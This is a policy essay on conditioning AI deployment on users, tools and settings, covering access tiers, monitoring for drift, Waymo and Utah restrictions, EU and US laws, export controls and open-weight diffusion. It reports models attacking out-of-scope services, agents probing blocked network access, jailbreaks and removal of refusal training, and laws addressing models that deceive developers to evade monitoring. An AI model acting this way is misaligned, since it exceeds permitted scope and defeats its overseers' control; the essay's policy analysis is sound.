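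An assessor would assign a system to a tier based on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use together with its safety record. Autonomy runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or create further agents. The system's tier is the highest that any of the four factors indicates, so a developer could not get a frontier model into Tier 1 by describing it as a teaching aid.

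The proposal has two advantages over company tiers. The body that draws the boundaries wouldn't sell the models, and a user rejected by one developer couldn't apply to another with looser rules. Unlike a plain capability threshold, the proposal also takes autonomy and setting into account.

But taking the highest of four ratings is a crude way to combine them. A system just short of Tier 3 on every measure would stay in Tier 2, although moderate capability, long independent operation and a sensitive setting can be dangerous together. The addition rule for chemicals exists to catch such cases. In other cases the method is too strict. A simple program that controls the pumps at a waterworks would go into Tier 3 because of where it operates, even if it had no capability worth restricting.

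Ordinary users would lose the most. Capability alone can put a system in Tier 3, so they would apparently lose access to models such as Astra, even with strong safeguards. OpenAI instead offers Astra to the public in one form and to vetted defenders in another. Assigning tiers to configurations would preserve that option, which is difficult to keep when tiers apply to whole systems. Toh and Jain want dangerous-capability tests to decide most cases near the boundary of Tier 3, but they leave the levels to existing company frameworks, which differ from one another.

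I would keep the independent body and the shared definitions of users and vetting, and apply them to a model together with its tools and safeguards. A public tier still could not replace the developer's own monitoring, because a vetted organisation can have a careless contractor.

### When an approval no longer matches actual use

An approval covers particular users, tools and settings at one moment, and any of these can change without anyone applying for a new approval. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how many company safety policies state when to repeat capability tests, including after release. Repeating the test on a fixed date will not catch a customer who connects a new tool the next morning, so the developer and the customer have to monitor their own records for signs of such changes.

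| Sign | What may have changed |
|---|---|
| Requests from a new department, supplier or network address | The users |
| Calls to a tool or outside service that the approval does not mention | The tools |
| A rise in the number of actions that the network limits block | The task, or the model's behaviour |
| Model output appearing in a product for customers | The setting |
| A model version other than the one that someone tested | The capability |
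| Longer runs, or many more copies at once | The number of attempts |
| Staff approving actions faster than they could read them | The supervision |
| A failure in use that no test had predicted | The evidence behind the approval |

OpenAI already logs which tools its staff's coding agents use and how often network limits block an action or require permission for it. A rise in blocked actions might mean only that a team has started a new project, but it might also mean that an agent keeps trying to access something it should not, so a person has to investigate.

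An approval should name the exact model version. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* page offers customers an address that leads to its latest specialised cyber model, currently GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI points that address at a newer model, the capability changes without any change to the customer's settings. The separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber is a sensible precaution for the same reason.

Even a low error rate can make a violation likely when a customer runs a model many times. In OpenAI's tests without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked a service outside its permitted scope in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one such attack at the 0.07% rate is about 30% over 500 runs and about 50% over 1,000. OpenAI recorded no such attacks when it included the safety instructions, so a customer who removes them changes the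 conditions under which that result was obtained.

Some signs should stop the system at once, such as an unknown user, an untested version or an agent outside its permitted network. Others, such as longer runs, can trigger a review while work continues. OpenAI took the first approach with the long-running model. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and replayed some earlier tasks under a monitor that could pause a session. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low severity. The company restored access only after this, and to a limited group.

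## Writing deployment conditions into law

A law is slower to change than a company's access tiers, which the company can rewrite at any time, and it also binds companies that would rather not comply. Its drafter therefore has to decide who must prove that the deployment conditions hold, who can check, and what happens when the conditions change. Two US state regulators gave fairly clear answers in autumn 2026, when each had to deal with a single AI system. Both left the system lawful but restricted the setting where it can be used.

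### Robotaxis on city streets but not freeways

On 5 November 2026, three driverless cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove into a construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) responded on 11 November by barring Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. The cars may still carry passengers on city streets, and Waymo may still test on freeways with a person behind the wheel.

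The department was mainly worried about construction zones, but it banned the cars from all freeways because the company could obey that broader condition and the public could check it. A rule to keep out of construction zones would have been useless, because the cars had failed to recognise them. Freeways are on every map, so Waymo can keep its cars off them by changing their routes, and any motorist can see a breach.

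The department could choose this narrow restriction because rules it had adopted in April allow targeted limits on a driverless fleet, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). By contrast, in October 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, another robotaxi company, altogether, which took Cruise's driverless cars off city streets as well.

The California DMV's freeway restriction on Waymo has no end date. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. These terms are reasonable given what happened earlier in the year. In May, seven of Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes, and the company paused freeway rides and recalled all 3,871 vehicles.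 It returned to freeways in July with new software, and within four months its cars were entering construction zones again. The reported terms don't include a pass mark, so Waymo and the DMV could still disagree about how much evidence is enough.

### Prescriptions with less and less supervision

In Utah, the condition is supervision by a doctor. Since 5 October, an AI system from the start-up Nolla Health has been able to prescribe acne treatments to patients who have not seen a doctor. The state waived its law requiring a licensed prescriber, but only for eight creams and gels. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the pilot is limited to adults with mild or moderate acne and excludes some groups, such as people who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system.

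HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages of supervision.

| Patients | What a doctor checks |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes out |
| Next 400 | Every prescription, in a weekly review after it goes out |
| All later patients | At least 10% of prescriptions, once a month |

The number of patients measures how much experience the system has, not how well it performs. Even if doctors find no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without a serious error, it could still be as high as 0.6%. The company also tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, according to its chief medical adviser in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. These uncertainties are tolerable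 for creams whose most likely side effects are redness and dry skin, but a regulator should not copy the same schedule for blood thinners.

The last stage is a weak check. If 10 prescriptions in 1,000 were wrong, a random 10% sample would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of them, and the doctor might see it a month late. Utah also gets other evidence, since Nolla must report harmful reactions within 24 hours and disclose how often its system and the reviewing doctors agree. It would be better to make each reduction in supervision depend on that rate of agreement. HealthDay reports that two other companies with new Utah pilots need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, so the state can look at the results first.

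The pilot lasts a year, and Utah may renew it for two more. If nobody acts, Nolla's permission ends, whereas California's restriction on Waymo continues. In both cases the default is the more cautious outcome, which is useful when a regulator is short of staff.

### Listed uses in the EU

Regulators can't write a separate order for every setting where people use a general-purpose model. The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for particular uses of AI and another for the most capable models.

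The Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure. The list includes AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Organisations that use one must assign competent people to oversee it, and suspend use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. These duties depend on the use and apply however capable the underlying model is. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks.

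The "intended purpose" of a system comes from its supplier's own instructions, sales material and technical documents, so a supplier could try to stay off the high-risk list by understating what its product is for. Article 25 partly addresses this. If a power company buys a general-purpose agent and changes its purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, the power company takes on the supplier's duties. The original supplier would normally have to help with information and technical access, but it can avoid this by clearly stating, for example in its terms of service, that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The power company can then be left with duties that it lacks the information to fulfil.

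For most listed uses, including those in critical infrastructure, the supplier assesses its own system before selling it. National authorities can ask for the documents later. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, much as chemical operators must update their safety documents before a major change.

The duties for most listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases to December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards were not ready. A hospital or power company that wants protection in December 2026 should therefore put the same requirements into its contracts.

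### Models that pose systemic risk

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and the burden of proving otherwise falls on the developer. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception, but the duties for models with systemic risk apply unless the Commission agrees.

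The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in an annex to the Act that include the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Deployment conditions can therefore bring a model under these rules, although most developers will meet the compute threshold first.

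Developers can sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the law. Those who sign must consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, what software others may integrate the model into and how much computing power will be available when it runs. Their tests must match what realistic attackers could get the model to do, as well as the tools and scaffolding it is expected to be used with. For example, a developer that expected customers to run a model as an agent could not test it only as a chatbot.

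Signatories must also send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies their decision to release the model and states the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This requirement is useful because if a developer writes that its case depends on vetted users and no access to live networks, the AI Office knows what to monitor, and the developer can't easily claim later that a change in those conditions was unimportant. The AI Office can request information, evaluate the model itself and, if necessary, have it restricted or withdrawn from the EU market. But it deals with the developer, so it may learn that a customer has given the model a new tool only if the developer finds out.

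The law is less clear about internal use. The Code covers risks during development for models that will reach the market, but a recital to the Act indicates that the duties should not apply to a model that its developer uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that kept its most dangerous model in-house to do AI research might therefore avoid the rules as long as it sold nothing based on that model.

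### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, closed some of that gap when it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenues above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework that includes their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They must also review their assessments and precautions before releasing a model or using it extensively internally.

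The definition of catastrophic risk combines capabilities with conditions. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, if the model contributes in one of three ways. The model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", or escape its developer's or user's control. The supervision condition applies to cyberattacks and serious crimes but not to weapons, which is sensible because a person who supervises a model in making a weapon is part of the danger.

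The framework must also address risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. SB 53 gives officials no power to run their own tests and doesn't require an outside audit.

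Companies must normally report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Without an injury, a model's misbehaviour counts only if the model deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test meant to bring out that behaviour does not count. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so lawyers could argue about whether it qualified. A duty to report any unauthorised access to an outside computer would have been simpler and would have covered the attack.

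SB 53 turns a company's voluntary thresholds into legal duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The company still sets the thresholds, and it can relax them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could have made the changes in its February policy under this rule. The law also requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and the report must include any general restrictions on the model's use. A customer who connects the model to a power network has no duty under SB 53.

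### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is law but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than SB 53. It would have banned large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The threshold for the ban was based on risk, and a court would have had to decide what was unreasonable.

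Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that replaced this ban with duties close to California's. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York will be stricter than California about speed and oversight, giving companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and having a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services supervise them. An office that already knows a company can ask better questions when a deployment condition changes. However, New York, like California, will regulate the developer and not its customers.

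The federal government may still interfere with both laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a December 2025 order as protecting AI companies from inconsistent and costly state rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the administration can challenge the law in court or ask Congress to override it.

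### The June executive order

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), uses the cyber capabilities of AI models as its trigger. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for those capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold and decides which models are "covered frontier models".

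A developer may ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer may also work with the government to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order creates no power to require a licence before release.

The threshold therefore helps determine who gets a model early. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. This is a reasonable use of a capability threshold, since a model that can find flaws in a hospital's network can also help the hospital repair them. But as the law firm A&O Shearman points out, the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

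Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot judge whether the threshold is too high, or whether the NSA tested a model with a realistic set of tools. Secrecy does make the benchmark harder to train for, and publishing it might help attackers. The order also does not specify what happens if a model gains capability after its assessment, for example through better scaffolding. A developer that does not want to know whether its model is covered can choose not to ask.

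### The ban on foreign access to two models

On 12 June, ten days after that order ruled out compulsory licensing under its own terms, the Commerce Department used another law to require Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

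Fable 5 was the public version of the model and had safeguards, while Mythos 5 was released to a limited group with some of those safeguards removed. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguard that stopped Fable 5 from finding software flaws. The company said it had received only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

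The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. A developer can see an account, a payment card and a network address, but none of these proves a person's nationality. The restriction took effect immediately, and Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to apply it selectively. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone worldwide, including Americans.

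Even a perfect nationality check would not have stopped a citizen from using the jailbreak. A condition based on whether Fable 5 could still help with hacking despite its safeguards would have addressed the hazard more directly. The product already sent cyber questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the government could have required Anthropic to show that this worked before restoring public access. Mythos 5 needed a different condition, such as a check on its users' identities, because some of its safeguards were off by design.

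Many businesses reach a model through other software, which created a further problem. Mondaq warns that a company might break such a rule if an internal tool or autonomous agent automatically sent a foreign employee's request to a restricted model. A law that regulates users should therefore specify whether the condition applies to the person who logs in, the person who benefits from the answer, or both.

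The dispute ended within three weeks. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the government eased some restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic had promised to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. Access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July. Mythos 5 became available again only to vetted US organisations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

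That outcome was close to a sensible conditional rule, with a safeguarded model for the public and a less restricted one for known organisations. But the government reached it through a private letter and negotiations, without publishing the evidence Anthropic had to provide, so other developers could not tell what would satisfy officials next time. At the government's request, OpenAI began with a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol for partners the administration had approved. California's order to Waymo was narrower and made it clearer to the company and the public how the restriction could end.

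### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar on 23 September would permanently ban superintelligent AI, whatever its deployment conditions, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The bill is unlikely to pass in the present Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

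*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, counts a system as superintelligent if it performs at least as well as people on a wide variety of tasks or "can easily be modified to exhibit" that level of ability. Under that wording, a developer could not defend a model by pointing to its refusal training or missing tools if someone could easily undo the training or add the tools. This has roughly the same effect as testing capability without safeguards, and the wording includes no separate conditions that could make the system lawful again.

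The definition would then depend on what "easily" means. A developer with the weights can change a model far more cheaply than a customer can. A modification might cost $100 or $10 million and take a day or a year. Like a good capability test, a definition should state who makes the change and with what budget, because otherwise a prosecutor and a developer could disagree about the same model and both be right.

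The sponsors' later press release, reposted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes the main definition differently. It refers to AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" and does not mention modification. This wording is narrower because it excludes a system that only matches people on many tasks. But summaries and press releases are not legally binding, and a court would apply the definition in the bill itself.

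The published bill, S. 5493, also has a second, broader prohibition. It would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", of which the bill lists six. Deployment includes internal use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of such a characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the characteristics include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

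*Reason* objects that the bill would punish systems for what they could do instead of the harm they have done. This objection is weak by itself, because laws on storing explosives also apply before any harm occurs, and waiting for harm makes little sense when it might be irreversible. *Reason*'s stronger objection is that the bill would outlaw models people already use. The sponsors themselves said that current models can hack into computers and automate AI research, and both abilities are on the bill's list.

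The bigger drafting problem is that the characteristics don't specify how much capability is enough. One is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. A model that automates a single experiment has some of that capacity, and so does one that replaces an entire laboratory. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. Nobody could say with confidence whether that counts as "greatly". The vagueness matters more here than in a voluntary policy because violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and the penalties would cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

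Advanced systems that the bill did not ban would need approval from the new department. Companies would have to prove their case in advance, submitting plans before development and getting final approval before public deployment. The department would also monitor advanced systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. It could use these powers to support conditional limits on models below the ban, if it chose to set them. There is still a case for a fixed limit on systems that can get around their deployment conditions, but the bill would also apply one to much more ordinary abilities.

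### Three deployments under these laws

The differences are easier to see with one capable model in three settings: a chat window where it can write attack code, its developer's test environment, and a power company that lets it operate substations.

| Law | Chat window | Developer's test environment | Power company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU list of high-risk uses | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the system is a safety component |
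| EU systemic-risk rules | Developer must assess the risk | Covered if the model will reach the EU market | Developer must consider foreseeable uses |
| SB 53 | Developer must follow its own framework | Framework must cover internal use | No duty for the power company |
| June executive order | Voluntary assessment | Voluntary assessment | Voluntary assessment |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, if passed | Banned if the model has a listed trait | Same ban | Same ban |

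None of these laws makes the power company's duties depend on how well its agent can hack. The EU's list can cover both a simple control program and a highly capable agent, while the rules that do consider capability apply to the developer. A conditional threshold needs the developer's test results as well as the power company's knowledge of which commands the agent may send.

The AI Act already requires developers of most general-purpose models to give companies that build on them information about the models' capabilities and limitations. A legislature could also require developers to give any operator of critical infrastructure that uses their models the results of specified hacking tests. An operator whose agent scored above a set level would have to require a person's approval before the agent acted on the live network, and show an inspector the settings. If the developer replaced the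 model, it would have to send new results before the operator could switch.

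## Where the storage comparison fails for software that can be copied

A duty to send test results to a power company is useful only while the developer knows who runs its model. If someone else gets the weights, the developer may never find out who is running them. Fertiliser merchants seldom have this problem, because removing a large stock takes many lorries.

Unlike a merchant who ships out ammonium nitrate, a developer whose model is copied still has the original. A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits. A one-gigabit-per-second line copies it in 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours. Under Seveso III, the lower-tier quantity of fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate is 1,250 tonnes, which fills 50 lorries carrying 25 tonnes each.

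### Five assumptions, tested on weights

Inspectors can weigh fertiliser, but the size of a model file is a poor guide to its danger. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Kimi K3, released a few weeks earlier by its competitor Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion. Yet US government testers described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. A regulator who ranked the two by size would have put the model less capable at cyber tasks in the higher tier. Counting copies works no better, because a second copy of a file gives an attacker no new information.

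Seveso III counts quantities of dangerous substances per establishment. A hosted model can run in several data centres, so the company that controls it is a better unit than the site. No single company controls an open-weight model, so it has no equivalent unit. Safety distances don't help in either case, because someone can use the model to attack a computer on another continent over the internet.

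Theft is also harder to notice. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so a stock check would not reveal it. The developer has to detect the copying itself from records of who opened the file and how much data left the network. The group that reportedly got into Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor had reached only a hosted model, so Anthropic could close its access. If the group had copied the weights, it could have kept using them after Anthropic closed its access.

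A stock of fertiliser costs about as much to replace as it did to buy. A leading AI model takes thousands of chips and months of work to train, but only a disk and an afternoon to copy. Police can take stolen nitrate out of circulation by recovering it, but after recovering a stolen disk they can't tell whether other copies of the model exist. Nearly all the protection therefore has to come before the first copy gets out.

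The assumption that the material is dangerous only in bulk is partly wrong for software. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test in which one copy of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of model work and $20.40. However, an attacker with thousands of targets needs many runs, and even one run of the largest models requires a rack of expensive chips.

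### How a capability leaves its approved conditions

A capability can spread beyond the conditions that a regulator or developer approved in five ways.

| Route | What spreads | What the first developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | The whole model, to the thief | Very little without finding every copy |
| Open release | The whole model, to everyone | Change the next model |
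| Modification | The capability without its safeguards | Nothing, once the weights are out |
| Training on its outputs | Part of the capability, in another model | Close accounts and limit what the outputs contain |
| Independent rediscovery | A similar capability, in an unrelated model | Nothing |

Open release differs from theft mainly in scale and intent. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, improve safeguards on existing copies, control access or withdraw the model.

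*A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reported that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because it considered the model so good at exploiting flaws. During the delay, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. The access tiers were similar to OpenAI's, but they no longer restricted who could use the model once the weights were public.

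A model's refusals don't last long after release either. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment says that whoever holds the weights may be able to undo refusal training, even if no user of the hosted version could get round it. Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 so that it refused less but still did most of its normal work. In separate tests, the security firm Irregular found that the unaltered GLM-5.3 did not refuse any of the offensive tasks it was given.

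The fourth route is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate the answers of an existing one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's technology, and argues that Kimi K3's poor hacking results fit the accusation. The results may fit because a hosted model that refuses hacking requests gives an imitator few hacking answers to learn from. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thinks imitation of Claude explains part of Kimi K3's ability, but nothing close to all of it.

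If that reasoning is right, safeguards on a hosted model also slow the spread of its capability to other models, though perhaps not for long. Kimi K3 solved a third of the tasks on Moonshot's own hacking test in July. By October, after much more training, an unfiltered version of its successor solved nine-tenths.

That improvement is closer to rediscovery. Moonshot traced it to security material in its general training data and to security tasks among the many kinds of task the model practised. Any developer that wants a good coding model is likely to collect similar data, so it can reach the same capability without copying anyone. Storage law doesn't have this problem, because the rules for storing ammonium nitrate never depended on few people knowing how to make it.

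### How far open-weight models trail

The further open-weight models lag behind hosted ones, the longer restricting a hosted model can keep a capability scarce. To measure this lag, AISI matched new open-weight models with older hosted models that performed about as well on its hacking tests, then compared their release dates. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made a similar comparison for one of the same models in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Lee and Barry (2026) studied that model's successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*.

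Other measurements cover general ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) combines many benchmarks into one index. The researcher Sebastian Raschka used a different index, and HeadTopics summarises the results in *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
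| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General | The leading models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |

These numbers depend heavily on the choice of test. Lee and Barry estimate a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, while the US government estimates about 4. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so a drafter should trust the private tests more. Raschka's figure of 64 days is probably the most favorable to open models. His results show no steady trend. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 95 days for Kimi K3 in 2026.

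A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. AISI estimated that the time horizons of leading models on cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind can manage tasks a little over half as long as the leader can, and one seven months behind about a third as long. In Irregular's simulations, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10, although the two sets of tests were not identical.

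For a fixed level of danger, the months matter more than the ratio. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking skill. Five months later, Anthropic researchers concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that comparable models "have now arrived". On one benchmark of flaws in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but CAISI's separate tests also ranked GLM-5.3 above every earlier open-weight model.

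A lower price can make up for some of the remaining gap. The testing company Vals tried models on simulated company networks. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, against 81% for OpenAI's restricted cyber model. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol. An attacker with $10,000 could make at least 3,300 attempts with DeepSeek but fewer than 600 with GPT-6 Sol. If a capability threshold allows a fixed budget, a cheap model can cross it before a slightly better one that costs more.

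### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. The company said it had tried to make the weights safer to publish by removing security-related data at two stages of training, while keeping general coding tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It published the weights in early November. They take up about 5.6 terabytes in full or 1.4 terabytes compressed (ITHome, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). A one-gigabit line can copy the compressed file in about three hours.

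Removing data has an advantage over filters and refusal training, because a model that never learned a skill has to be taught it.

To measure the removal's effect, Moonshot also tested a version trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, and each model had three attempts at each task. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) and ITHome give these scores.

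| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

Every score in the table is a multiple of 1/21, so the test probably had 21 tasks. If so, the model solved 17 tasks after the removal instead of 19, a difference small enough that it could be chance. The released model also solved ten more tasks than Kimi K3. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing this comparison, which few developers do, but it is weak evidence that removing data works. It is fairly strong evidence that this removal did not make the model bad at hacking.

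The test also leaves out what a new owner might do. Someone with the weights and some security data could try to train the model on what it had missed, and could make more than three attempts on their own computer. A regulator would want to know how much it costs to bring the released model back up to 19 tasks. If it costs a few thousand dollars, the removal protects against few people other than casual users.

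Moonshot defends the release by comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro with other models. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* quotes its aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot adds that the model is behind hosted models that have been public for at least three months. Its published results on two other hacking tests support the ranking. On the Chrome benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 74.7%, compared with 83% for Claude Fable 5.1, 91% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 100% for GPT-6 Astra.

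But those hosted models have safeguards, and their developers can close an attacker's account, so the skill an attacker can get from Astra in practice is much lower than its score. A fair comparison would compare the released weights with the hosted models as the public can use them, or with other weights that anyone can already download. Under Moonshot's rule, open weights could stay a few months behind the most dangerous hosted models indefinitely, however dangerous those models became.

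### Computing power as the new quantity

A limit on quantity can still work if it applies to chips. Anyone with a large disk can store Kimi K3, but few people have the chips to run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the file takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's recommended set-up includes 64 or more AI chips. Mozilla describes such models as open but says most people who have them can't run them.

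*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and their recipient, owners would report every resale or move, and inspectors would check that the chips were at their recorded locations. Chips meet almost all the assumptions that model weights do not. Inspectors can count them, they have a physical location, a stolen chip is missing from its slot, and the owner needs a supplier to replace it.

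The effect of a limit on chips depends on the model. The MIRI proposal described earlier would forbid anyone from gathering more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, which is too little to hold Kimi K3. GLM-5.3, at one byte per parameter, takes 320 gigabytes and would fit on five H100s. The limit would therefore stop people from running Kimi K3 outside a monitored site, but they could still run GLM-5.3, which was better at hacking.

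A limit on chips would also allow more capable models over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the leading models from a year earlier or less. A drafter should expect to lower the limit regularly, and it would eventually cover ordinary gaming computers.

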